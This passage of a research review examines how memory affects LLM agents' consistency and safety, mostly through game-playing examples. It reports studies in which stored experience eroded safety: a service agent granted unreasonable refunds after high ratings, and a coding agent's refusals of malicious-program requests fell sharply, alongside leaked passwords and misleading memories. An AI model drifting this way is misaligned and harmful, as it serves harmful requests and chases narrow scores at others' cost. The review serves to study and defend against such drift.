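The idea of the tea came from the model's training, not from the agent's notes, though the notes could help the error persist. For a second run, the prompt included an instruction to play as a newcomer and disregard prior knowledge of the game. The agent then avoided several errors of this type, but the instruction may also have kept it from using some useful knowledge.

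All of this happened within single playthroughs, so it is not direct evidence about memory between games. But the same mechanism should apply there, because once the code has replaced the original events with a summary, the agent is in much the same position as one starting a new game with only its notes. Some false notes would become harmless in a new game, such as one about where the player is standing, but "The guard wants tea" would still mislead the agent.

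### Do agents copy what they retrieve?

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested the first premise with three agents. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one predicts the path a car should take, and one classifies attacks on networked devices. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini. For each new task, the software running the agent retrieves one to four similar past tasks, along with what the agent did, and puts them in the prompt as examples.

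The more a new task resembled the retrieved ones, the more the agent's output resembled the old outputs. The researchers call this "experience following." This pattern alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

In a second, more convincing test, Xiong and colleagues had the driving agent retrieve the same examples as before but replaced its stored outputs with correct ones. Performance rose immediately. When the agent stored all of its own work, it fell further behind this error-free version as the test went on, as one would expect if old errors were producing new ones.

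The researchers also compared four rules for what to store. Each agent began with the same 100 or 180 examples. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed successfully.

| What the agent adds to its store | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All of its work | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Work that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
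| Work that agrees with the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

On two of the three tasks, storing everything was clearly worse than storing nothing new. But with a strict filter on what was stored, imitation more than doubled the first agent's accuracy, which is the best objection to treating imitation as a danger. Agents imitate good work as readily as bad, so the harm depends on what gets into the store.

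The strict filter used the known right answers as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. Games seldom provide an equivalent, because it is hard to tell which actions led to the final result (the credit assignment problem).

There is also evidence against the first premise, because agents often ignore condensed lessons, as the Othello player did with its rule about corners. The agents here received worked examples, which are much easier to copy than advice, so the premise looks stronger for episodic records than for reflective memory.

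### When the score leaves something out

The clearest example of a narrow signal comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025). A customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, storing its past actions and the feedback on them. Every ten rounds, the researchers asked it ten test questions.

The agent's safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. After that, it associated refunds with high ratings. The rating was a fair measure of customer satisfaction, but it didn't account for what the refund cost the business.

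The agent built this memory through its own dealings, although the customers were simulated. The result comes from a single run with ten test questions, so each answer moves it by ten percentage points. Based on the logs, the refund is a plausible cause of the collapse, but deleting that one record and rerunning the later rounds would be a better test.

For a larger comparison, Shao and colleagues wrote memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each case contained past actions with feedback, followed by a new request for which the highly rated action was wrong. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

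With the stored examples in memory, leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the harmful action in more than 60 percent of cases. None of the seven models chose it without them, which is strong evidence that the examples caused the behavior. But the researchers designed the examples to point toward the wrong action, so the figure does not measure how often an agent would accumulate such memories on its own.

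### Misleading memories and biased feedback

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also starts from constructed memories, which mix sound entries with misleading ones. Most of the misleading entries are largely accurate but omit a warning, or describe only the times a risk turned out well. The test has 108 cases in which the agent answers questions on subjects such as health and finance, and 83 in which it carries out tasks with tools such as email.

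Each case has three rounds, and the code stores the agent's response after each one. Some versions add a simulated user who praises risky shortcuts and criticizes cautious answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over nine models.

| Type of case | Feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | None | 76.2 | 77.5 | 75.2 |
| Questions | Biased | 76.2 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
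| Tool tasks | None | 75.6 | 81.6 | 84.3 |
| Tool tasks | Biased | 74.5 | 85.6 | 90.1 |

The paper's summary combines the two types of case and reports a larger rise with feedback, from 71.6 to 87.8 percent. The individual results average 75.4 percent in the first round, so the 71.6 figure seems to be a mistake.

Agents answering questions got worse when someone rewarded their risky answers, but not when they merely stored their own answers. The biased feedback did more damage than the accumulation of answers, which supports the second premise.

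Rates on the tool tasks seem to rise even without feedback, probably because the later tasks were harder. When Xie and colleagues ran two of the models on these tasks with no memory, their rates still rose from about 78 to 89 percent over the three rounds. Memory mattered on the questions, where removing it lowered the first-round rate from 85.2 to 50.5 percent for Qwen3-32B and from 67.0 to 27.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

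*MemEvoBench* and the hand-written cases may overstate the risk of memory, because they used bad signals on purpose and real customers do not always reward recklessness. A designer who foresees the refund problem can also include the cost of refunds in the score, but cannot correct for omissions that nobody has thought of.

### When the next task is different

Memories of harmless work can also be a problem. SE-Agent is a coding agent that distills general strategies from its past attempts. Shao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B and had it work through 50 real software problems three times. They then put the resulting strategies into its prompt and gave it 160 requests for malicious programs.

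The table shows the effect, along with the results from the 40 hand-written cases. The last column shows the results with an added reminder that memories are for reference only and that the agent must decide independently.

| Measure | Where the memory came from | No memory | Memory | Memory and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused a harmful coding request | The agent's own work | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
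| Succeeded in a harmful coding request | The agent's own work | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Chose the harmful action in a hand-written case | The researchers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The number of refused requests fell from 159 to 87, and the number of successes rose from 1 to 33. The other 40 responses were neither, which can happen when the agent writes irrelevant or incomplete code. The reminder restored 12.5 of the 45 percentage points by which refusals had fallen.

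This is probably the most worrying result in the study, because the agent produced the memory itself while doing legitimate work. It is less clear why the memory had this effect. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without enough reflection, and that safety training may be shallow and easily worn away. The study had no placebo, as with SPARTAN's playbooks, so any long text about solving coding problems might have had the same effect by making the model more willing to write code. The result also comes from only one model and one set of strategies.

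Agents with carried-over memory can sometimes cope with a change of task. Xiong and colleagues sorted the health-record and driving tasks into three groups and presented one group after another, so that the type of task changed abruptly. With a strict filter on the memory store, the agents did about as well as they did without the abrupt changes. But the tasks still belonged to the same job. Going from bug fixes to requests for malware is a much larger change, and the old strategies contained nothing about when to refuse.

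### Why a rising count proves nothing

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, asked whether an agent becomes less safe as its memory grows through ordinary work, without any attacker. They call this effect "temporal memory contamination." One way to look for it is to count violations over time, such as replies that leak private information or make unauthorized promises.

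The first test used 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, dating from the 20 months to August 2001. The count rose for an agent with memory, but also for one without. A cumulative count can never fall, and the emails were changing, because the company was nearing collapse and its correspondence became heavier and more sensitive. Similarly, a count of Alice's bad votes over 50 games would rise whatever her memory contained, and it would rise faster if her opponents improved.

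To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers replay the first ℓ interactions and then freeze a copy of the store, called a memory snapshot. They run the same test inputs, called probes, on every snapshot and on a baseline with no memory. The code does not add the answers to the store, so testing leaves the memory unchanged.

Let U_a(x, ℓ) be 1 if probe x produces a memory-induced violation with memory system a after ℓ interactions, and 0 otherwise. It is 1 only if three conditions hold: the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the agent retrieved. With n probes, the rate is:

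q_a(ℓ) = [ U_a(x₁, ℓ) + U_a(x₂, ℓ) + … + U_a(xₙ, ℓ) ] / n

The study used 40 probes for each snapshot and took a snapshot every 200 interactions. The numbers below are invented.

| | After 200 interactions | After 1,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers with memory | 8 | 18 |
| Those also unsafe without memory | 3 | 3 |
| Those safe without memory but not traceable to it | 1 | 1 |
| Memory-induced violations | 4 | 14 |
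| q | 4/40 = 0.10 | 14/40 = 0.35 |

Since the probes are identical, harder questions can't explain the rise from 0.10 to 0.35.

### What grew with exposure

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory systems on the Enron emails and on two invented streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. On the invented streams, systems that searched widely through old material reached rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. A system that kept only recent messages mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on the Enron emails were lower but followed the same pattern.

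Shuffling the interactions generally did not remove the upward trend, so the content of the agent's memory seems to matter more than the order in which it arrived. However, one system with a tree-shaped memory did much better after a full shuffle.

Summaries added another risk. In one example, the agent had seen emails saying that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. Its memory system condensed this into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email. Each step looks reasonable, but the result was a wrong generalization from accurate records.

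The researchers chose probes on which at least one memory system had already failed in a pilot, so the rates do not measure how often such failures occur in everyday use. Randomly chosen probes produced the same upward trend at lower rates.

A bigger difficulty is that the language model that judged the answers reported too many violations. When a person checked 855 pairs of answers, the judge had found every memory-induced violation that the person found, but only 81 of its 161 positive labels were correct. The reported rates are therefore upper bounds. The researchers argue that the judge's mistakes do not depend on how much the agent has stored, so they cannot create a false trend.

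That may be too optimistic, because the judge's false alarms could also increase with exposure. The judge wrongly flagged about 17 percent of the safe answers written with memory, compared with about 5 percent of those written without it. Some of these false alarms arose when the agent gave people their own information, and a larger store holds more of that information.

In another of their experiments, a program checked for violations instead of a judge. The agents worked directly on a person's computer and kept their memory in plain text files. The researchers placed unique fake passwords in the computer's files, and the program checked whether any of them appeared in the agent's output, in files it wrote or in its tool calls. The violation rate rose with the amount of memory in all seven combinations of model and platform.

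This supports the trend, though each combination had only 20 probes, so GPT-5.4's highest rates on the two platforms, 0.10 and 0.30, represent two and six probes. The memory was also partly constructed, because the researchers surrounded a fixed risky note about an earlier workflow with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated work. The experiment suggests that an agent becomes less careful with a risky note as other text builds up around it, but it does not test whether risky notes become more common.

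### Checking the store

The fourth premise is that nobody reviews what the agent has stored. Kasneci and Kasneci worry that memory becomes "silently authoritative," meaning that the agent later treats a passing remark or a temporary error as established knowledge. The best objection is that a program can do the reviewing, and evidence suggests it could do so at three points.

Deleting records from the memory store can make an agent perform worse if a poor reviewer chooses which ones to delete. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor work. When they judged the work against the right answers, deletion raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3 to 67.7 percent. When a language model judged the work instead, accuracy fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent.

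A program can also intervene at retrieval, before the model writes anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a check that compares the people and details in a request with those in each retrieved item, and also uses similarity scores and the items' age. If the check predicts a violation, the code can drop the suspect items, answer without memory or send the case for verification.

The check caught 97.0 percent of violations in the medical practice and 98.4 percent at the registrar, but it also raised many false alarms. Its published F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of warnings that were correct, were 0.692 and 0.573. These imply that only about 54 and 40 percent of its warnings were correct. In Avalon, a check like this could stop Alice from assuming in game 9 that Bob has the same role he had in game 5, but it might also suppress a useful note about how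 he behaves when he is evil.

Finally, the agent can check remembered items as it uses them. In *MemEvoBench*, a general instruction to be critical of retrieved content lowered the first-round rate of harmful answers to questions from 76.2 to 55.5 percent, but lowered the rate on tool tasks by only about three points. Xie and colleagues got better results by giving agents a tool for correcting misleading entries. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round rate fell from 67.0 to 19.0 percent on questions and from 74.7 to 54.2 percent on tool tasks. The agent could also search the web when answering questions, so outside facts may explain part of that improvement. In later rounds, most models became worse at recognizing misleading entries.

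Shao and colleagues also recommend keeping a permanent log of every change an agent makes to itself, so that someone can restore an earlier version. This would have been useful for the service agent, whose trouble began at an identifiable point. It would be harder to use against the gradual growth in the email tests, where the problem may not come from any single entry.

### Which premises hold in games

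Imitating past behaviour is most clearly a problem for agents that retrieve old moves. In EpicStar, the StarCraft II agent, a bad record would lead directly to a bad move. Agents that store written lessons may fail to follow good advice at least as often as they follow bad advice.

The narrow signal is less of a problem when the designer only wants the agent to win. Even then, a win is a poor guide to whether individual moves were good, as the scoring in the Werewolf experience pool showed. If the designer also wants the agent to keep its promises or play fairly, a record of wins doesn't measure that, just as customer ratings didn't measure the cost of refunds. The fall in refusals has no close parallel in a game where the code accepts only legal moves, but it would matter if the same agent used its game memory in other work.

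Situations routinely change in many games, including Avalon and Slay the Spire 2. Games do make it easier to check for false records, because a program can use the log and the revealed roles to catch most of them with little computation.

None of these studies applied the snapshot test to a game, but it would be simple to do. A researcher could freeze Alice's memory store after 0, 10, 20 and 40 games and give her the same 40 Avalon positions each time, with and without her memory. The researcher could use the hidden roles to identify mistaken votes instead of relying on an unreliable judge. The formula would also need to count the cases in which memory turns a bad answer into a good one. It currently counts only the reverse, so a store that made four good votes bad and ten bad votes good would appear only harmful.

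## Inter-game consistency: what it can mean and how it might be achieved

The snapshot test could show that Alice votes differently after forty games than after ten. She may have learned something, or she may have relied on a bad note, so the difference isn't necessarily a fault. We need to know which kind of consistency we want before asking whether memory makes an agent consistent.

### Four senses of consistency

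*Stable results* means that the agent does about equally well each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by running each task several times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the score for that task is:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, so a high score does not imply skill.

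An agent makes *stable decisions* if it acts the same way whenever it faces the same situation. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates an agent's choice of procedure from the details it fills in. In Avalon, for example, Alice might always accuse someone after a failed mission but vary whom she accuses. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs in which four models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions on identical inputs. The models were right 82 to 87 percent of the time on tasks where they produced one or two sequences, compared with 41 to 65 percent where they produced four or more. Task difficulty probably causes both the variation and the errors, so forcing an agent to repeat itself would not necessarily make it more accurate.

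*Stable conduct and aims* means that in every role the agent keeps to the same standards, such as following the rules and trying to win for its own side.

*Compatible beliefs* means that everything the agent has stored can be true at once. "Bob is evil" and "Bob is good" are compatible only if each is stored with the game it refers to.

An agent can have any one of these without the others, as these invented cases show.

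| Alice has | but lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stable results | Stable decisions | She wins half her games, sometimes by suspecting quiet players and sometimes by suspecting talkative ones |
| Stable decisions | Stable results | She approves every first team, and wins or loses depending on who is on it |
| Stable decisions | Compatible beliefs | Her store holds two contradictory lessons, but the code always retrieves the same one |
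| Stable conduct | Stable decisions | She always plays to win, but the same evidence leads her to accuse Bob one day and Charlie the next |
| Compatible beliefs | Stable conduct | Her notes are all true, but in some games she uses them to repay old favors instead of helping her side |

### Four hard cases

A learning agent should change. If Alice stops clearing players after one successful mission, her decisions become less stable but her play improves. She should change her beliefs when she gets good new evidence and otherwise keep them. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) tests for both abilities. Each trial establishes a fact and then introduces something that may challenge it, such as a valid update or a conflicting claim from an unreliable source. The agent then answers questions about the present state, the earlier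 state and the source of its information. In Avalon, the roles revealed at the end of a game are a valid update, but an accusation from Charlie during the game is not.

Lying is a legal move in Avalon, so Alice can lie as the Assassin, tell the truth as a servant and still be consistent if she tries to win by permitted means in both roles. Her manner should also be much the same in both, so that the others believe her when she is good. Suppose she goes quiet in 60 percent of her evil games and 20 percent of her good ones. A servant who gives her a 50 percent chance of being evil should raise it to 75 percent when she goes quiet, because 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If she goes quiet in 40 percent of games whatever her role, the servant learns nothing about her role from her silence. Any habit that differs by role, of the kind Ellawela's agents seemed to describe in their notes, would help the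 others work out which role she has.

Against an opponent who exploits patterns, the agent should keep its mixture of actions stable and its individual actions unpredictable. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which rock beating scissors gives the winner 4 points and the loser 0, any other win gives 3 and 1, and a tie gives each player 2. In equilibrium, a player chooses rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Against that mixture, every choice averages 2 points. A player who always chooses paper is perfectly consistent, but an opponent who notices can play scissors and score 3 points every round.

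Language models have difficulty choosing actions at random with the right probabilities. *Failure to Mix* (2025) describes models that worked out the right probabilities but failed to follow them. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models that were given the probabilities usually picked the likelier action. Showing them their past choices did not help, because they then alternated, filled quotas or repeated themselves. With a random-number tool, models mostly followed the probabilities, but some declined to use it as their own prize rose. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports more success with a prompting method, tested in 100-game matches against a strong rock-paper-scissors opponent. The right probabilities also depend on the opponent. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that strong models stopped randomizing against weaker opponents and exploited their patterns, which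 can be good play.

The last case is a change of rules, as when an agent playing evil moves from five-player Avalon to a seven-player game and still believes that one fail card is always enough. Its decisions may be stable, but the belief is now false. A lesson that states its conditions, such as "With five players, one fail card is enough", stays true in both games, so the agent can change its play without changing its beliefs.

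### A way to measure changes in decisions

The following measure is invented for illustration, though researchers have used most of its parts. An experimenter fixes an Avalon position in which Alice is the leader and must choose one partner. The experimenter presents this position to her many times with her memory snapshot from game 10, then many times with the one from game 20, and counts her choices.

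| Partner | Snapshot from game 10 | Snapshot from game 20 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Charlie | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Diana | 10% | 10% | 0 |

If p and q are the two sets of probabilities, the distance between them is:

distance = ½ × Σ | p(a) − q(a) |, summed over the actions a

Here it is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.3, so at least 30 of every 100 choices would have to change to turn one pattern into the other.

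Some of this distance may be noise. We can estimate how much by giving the position to the *same* snapshot in two separate batches and comparing the answers. With 100 answers in each batch, two batches from the game 10 snapshot would differ by about 0.07 on average from sampling alone. Subtracting that from the measured distance leaves 0.23. This subtracts slightly too much, since noise adds less to a large difference than to no difference at all, but it keeps us from mistaking random variation in a model's answers for a change in the model.

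Published studies use similar controls. *ManimAgent* (2026), about an agent for visual education, runs the same test tasks with frozen memory snapshots of 0, 50, 100 and 200 entries. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures the harm from biased memories after subtracting the harm from having any memories in the prompt. *ContextEcho* (2026), which studies long coding sessions, compares the real history with filler of the same length.

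The distance measures how much Alice has changed, but not whether she has improved. Judging improvement requires an independent evaluator, such as a program that plays out many games from this position, with the hidden roles dealt in every way the evidence allows. Suppose it finds that her side wins 45 percent of games with Bob, 55 percent with Charlie and 30 percent with Diana. Her expected win rate has then risen from 45.5 to 48.5 percent. If the figures for Bob and Charlie were swapped, it would have fallen from 50.5 to 47.5 percent, with the same distance. Alice's own model would be a poor evaluator because it may contain the same mistakes. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the evaluator has to judge the whole mixed strategy against an opponent who knows its probabilities, or it will recommend one action every time.

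### MEMO: searching for a prompt and a set of lessons

*MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, aims to make agents both stronger and more stable. It first shows how fragile game results can be. Six models played a tournament of Kuhn poker, a three-card game, under five prompts that gave the same rules in different styles, such as a gladiator's challenge or a spy's briefing. The ranking of the models often changed with the prompt.

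Their method searches for a good prompt and builds up lessons at the same time, without changing the model's weights:

1. The code starts with eight candidate prompts. Each plays 50 games against the same model using a default prompt.
2. It rates each candidate by its estimated skill minus the uncertainty in that estimate, so three lucky wins count for little.
3. The model reads a sample of the finished games and writes lessons. It adds new ones to a memory bank and merges similar ones. If a new lesson contradicts an old one, the method calls for removing both.
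4. The code keeps the best candidates found so far and creates new ones, either by adding a random style of play or by using the lessons. Three-quarters of the candidates also receive a sample of lessons in their prompts.
5. After the first cycle, about 40 percent of games start from a stored position, with a preference for rare ones.

Five cycles take 2,000 games. The researchers then tested the best prompt in 50 games against each of three other models, and repeated the whole process three times. The table gives win rates, with Qwen's figures taken from Xie and colleagues' later conference presentation. The last column shows the same Qwen model after reinforcement learning on 38,000 games.

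| Game | GPT-4o-mini, before and after | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after | Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNegotiation (trading goods) | 31.3 and 54.9 | 24.0 and 48.0 | 41.1 |
| TwoDollar (dividing $2) | 32.2 and 52.4 | 17.1 and 48.4 | 30.4 |
| Kuhn poker | 39.1 and 55.6 | 45.3 and 60.0 | 52.7 |
| Briscola (a trick-taking card game) | 0.3 and 42.7 | 2.8 and 31.5 | 53.3 |
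| SimpleTak (connecting two edges of a board) | 21.4 and 41.8 | 15.1 and 36.9 | 47.3 |
| Average win rate | 25.1 and 49.5 | 20.9 and 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Reported relative variation | 44.9 and 6.4 | 30.1 and 7.0 | 43.3 |

The gains in win rate are large and appear in every game. For Qwen, reinforcement learning reached the same average with 19 times as many games. *MEMO*'s abstract describes reinforcement learning as more effective in games of perfect information, where nothing is hidden. But SimpleTak is the only such game in the set, and reinforcement learning had its biggest lead in Briscola, where players hide their cards.

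### How much steadier did MEMO make its agents?

The evidence on stability is much weaker than the last row of the table suggests. According to the published results, MEMO's figure is the standard error over three separate runs, divided by the average win rate. The reinforcement learning figure, 43.3 percent, comes from a single trained model and is the standard deviation of its win rates against three different *opponents*, divided by their average. Calculated the second way, MEMO's figure for Qwen is about 55 percent. The experiment therefore can't show that MEMO is steadier than reinforcement learning from run to run.

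Dividing the standard deviation by the average win rate also makes methods that win more look more consistent. The researchers compared MEMO with three other methods that rewrite prompts automatically: TextGrad, MIPRO and GEPA. With GPT-4o-mini, MEMO's relative variation was 6.4 percent and theirs ranged from 11.3 to 18.4 percent. But the standard deviation of win rates between runs averaged 5.3 percentage points for MEMO, compared with 4.1 for TextGrad, 5.3 for MIPRO and 3.2 for GEPA. MEMO's runs were no more alike than the others', and its relative variation was lower because it won more. The same effect probably inflates the relative variation before MEMO, since the agent won almost none of its Briscola games and one extra win in a run would change the ratio greatly.

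It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from memory. On three of the games, GPT-4o-mini averaged 23.8 percent with the default prompt, 27.1 with the search over prompts alone, 34.2 with the memory bank alone, and 48.1 with both the search and the bank. Search with stored positions but no memory bank reached 41.6, and adding the bank raised this to 50.2. The bank seems to help, but the gain ranges from 9 to 21 points depending on what else the agent has. Xie and colleagues did not report how each part affected the variation between runs.

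Some lessons helped in games other than the ones they came from. A prompt and memory bank from SimpleTak raised GPT-4o-mini's win rate in Kuhn poker to 65.0 percent, while those from Kuhn poker itself raised it to only 57.2 percent. With 50 games per condition, the difference could be luck. It could also mean that the agent had mainly learned general habits, such as giving its moves in the right format. Given GPT-4o-mini's context, Grok 4 Fast gained 23 points in TwoDollar but lost 8 in Briscola and 6 in Kuhn poker, where it was already strong.

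### Unreliable play in the MindGames competition

An agent that makes illegal moves is inconsistent in a more basic way. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition at the NeurIPS conference in which 76 teams entered 944 agents. The games were Secret Mafia, which resembles Werewolf; Codenames, where one player gives one-word clues to a partner; Colonel Blotto, where players secretly divide troops between battlefields; and a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows the percentage of games with at least one invalid move.

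| Game | First stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Secret Mafia | 77.9 | 50.3 |
| Codenames | 85.4 | 38.6 |
| Colonel Blotto | 16.5 | 8.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are partly due to the software, which replaced any invalid choice with cooperation. An agent could be reliable in one game and unreliable in another. STARS, which placed second in its division, made no errors in 105 games of Colonel Blotto and 163 of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but gave illegal clues in 17 of 69 games of Codenames. In Secret Mafia, some agents tried to protect players who were already out of the game.

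These errors make stable results hard to interpret. The top small-model agent in Secret Mafia made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while an opponent made one in 129 of them. Opponents' errors ended 61 of those games. The games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, so some wins required little more than making legal moves until an opponent failed to. The report recommends publishing error rates beside the rankings. It also recommends publishing results for each role, because the mafia side had a clear advantage.

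An average can also hide big differences between roles. One team raised its agent's win rate as a villager from 16 to 60 percent, while its rate as a mafia member stayed between 88 and 96 percent. Several teams found that their models were reluctant to lie outright as mafia. This behavior is consistent in one sense, since the models stay honest in every role, but it conflicts with the aim of winning.

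### Does memory bring consistency?

A memory can make an agent more consistent between games by letting it look up what it did last time, but only if the record is accurate, the code retrieves the right part of it, the model uses what it retrieves, and the lesson is still valid.

Repeatedly rewriting an agent's memory can make it less accurate, even when the experiences behind that memory are correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 19 grid puzzles to GPT-5.4, which could solve all of them without any memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after every puzzle. After ten passes through the set, it solved only 52.6 percent of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. Both methods used the same solutions, so the repeated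 rewriting caused the decline. The causes the researchers identified include lessons that lost the conditions under which they applied and lessons that merged unrelated kinds of puzzle.

They also let coding agents manage their own memory over 400 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | No memory | Highest score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
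| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that every model's score rises and then falls to its no-memory level or below, but Claude Sonnet 5 still finished 8 points above its no-memory level. Some decline is likely by chance when it is measured from the highest of many scores, though the falls of 22 points are harder to explain by chance.

Retrieval adds a source of variation that an agent without memory doesn't have. As the store grows, the agent may retrieve different lessons for the same position in game 30 than in game 10, even if nothing relevant has happened in between. An old lesson can drop out of the prompt even though it may be as useful as before.

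Whether a model uses a lesson depends partly on the lesson's form. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* attributes models' neglect of condensed lessons to vague wording, biases in the underlying model, and tasks where general knowledge is enough. Showing an agent its own earlier answer may not keep it consistent either. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that reverse a decision when their previous output appears in the prompt.

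Finally, an agent may have the current information and still act on wrong information. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Flash all the evidence it needed to answer 306 questions about long conversations. The model got 36 wrong, and two language-model judges agreed that in 16 of those it had used a wrong value instead of the current one. Human judges tended to find fewer such cases. An Avalon agent with this weakness could read that the current game has seven players and still plan its sabotage as if there were five.

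If all four premises hold, memory should make decisions steadier in the situations its lessons cover. Results may still vary, because the other players are learning too.

### Ways to make an agent more consistent

Designers have several ways to strengthen these premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Method | What it should stabilize | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules kept apart from lessons | Conduct | Tested for legal moves |
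| Labels for role and conditions | Beliefs and decisions | Tested only along with other changes |
| Sources and counts for each lesson | Beliefs | Mostly proposed |
| Testing a lesson before keeping it | Results | Tested on whole prompts, less on single lessons |
| Reconciling and deleting lessons | Beliefs | Tested, with mixed results |
| Restoring an earlier snapshot | Results | Tested for prompts and settings, proposed for memory stores |
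| Training | Decisions and results | Tested |

If the agent can't edit its fixed rules, as in Cheng and colleagues' design with separate layers, a bad lesson at least can't overwrite them. The competition suggests that code should also enforce the rules. The winning team, In2AI, trained its agent with a program that checked every move, and the agent made no errors in Colonel Blotto and only four in 69 games of Codenames. But a program can check only what someone can write as code, such as whether a clue is legal. It can't easily tell whether Alice is still trying to win for her own side.

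Labelling lessons with the conditions under which they apply addresses the loss of those conditions that Zhang and colleagues found. In their tests, writing lessons separately for each type of task worked better than mixing the types. A team in *MINDGAMES* similarly separated advice by role. Its agent drew advice from games it had won, dropped advice that conflicted, and added the rest to the instructions for the relevant role. Its win rate rose from 70 to 78 percent, though the advice may have produced that gain even without being separated by role.

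*Generative Agents* stores sources with each reflection, but these leave out the counterexamples that a full count would include. Suppose Bob was quiet in four of his five evil games but also in three of his five good ones. His silence should then raise the chance that he is evil only from 50 to 57 percent. The *Generative Agents* experiment did not measure whether citing sources made agents more consistent.

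In MEMO, adding a search over prompts to the memory bank raised the average from 34.2 to 48.1 percent, which is the best evidence for testing lessons before keeping them. That search tested each prompt as a whole, so a useless lesson could be kept because the others in the prompt were useful. Testing lessons one at a time on held-out positions would be more precise, and scoring the moves with a solver should take far fewer trials than counting wins.

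Reconciling lessons risks losing good ones. MEMO's rule of removing both sides of a contradiction would delete Alice's mistaken lesson about trusting Bob early, but also her sound one about not clearing players too soon. In their published instructions for this step, however, Xie and colleagues tell the model to remove redundant or vague entries and do not mention contradictions, so it's unclear how often the rule applied. Zhang and colleagues had more success when they let agents keep raw records. Agents that could choose whether to keep these records, delete them or turn them into lessons mostly kept them, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to write lessons every time. Agents that could only keep or delete records did just as well. As raw records accumulate, though, they will eventually take a lot of computation to read, and a person or a program will have to condense them.

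*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that evaluations of systems with memory should cover how well they recover from failure. The obvious way to recover is to restore an earlier snapshot of the memory. EvoTest's gains in a text adventure were unstable when it chose its settings greedily, and it did better when it could return to older ones. In the table above, GLM 5.2's best store was worth 22 points more than its final one. A designer would have to identify the best snapshot on separate test positions, since the highest score may be a fluke. Restoring it would also erase anything true that the agent had learned since, such as a change in the rules. Keeping the full game log and restoring only the lessons would avoid most of that loss.

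Training can teach a model to use its memory, as LaMer does across repeated attempts. The competition provides a similar result for memory within a game. One team gave a small model a structured record of what each player had said and what role they seemed to have, and its win rate in Secret Mafia fell from 25 to 16.7 percent. After the team trained the model on games played by a stronger one, the same design won 45 percent of its games. In2AI's trained 8-billion-parameter model finished ahead of agents built on GPT-5 across the other three games.

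Training can also stabilize the wrong behavior. In another study, trained agents drifted toward always defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in Colonel Blotto they learned to beat particular opponents. A designer can delete a bad lesson from a text file, but removing a bad habit from a model's weights requires retraining the model or reverting to an older version.
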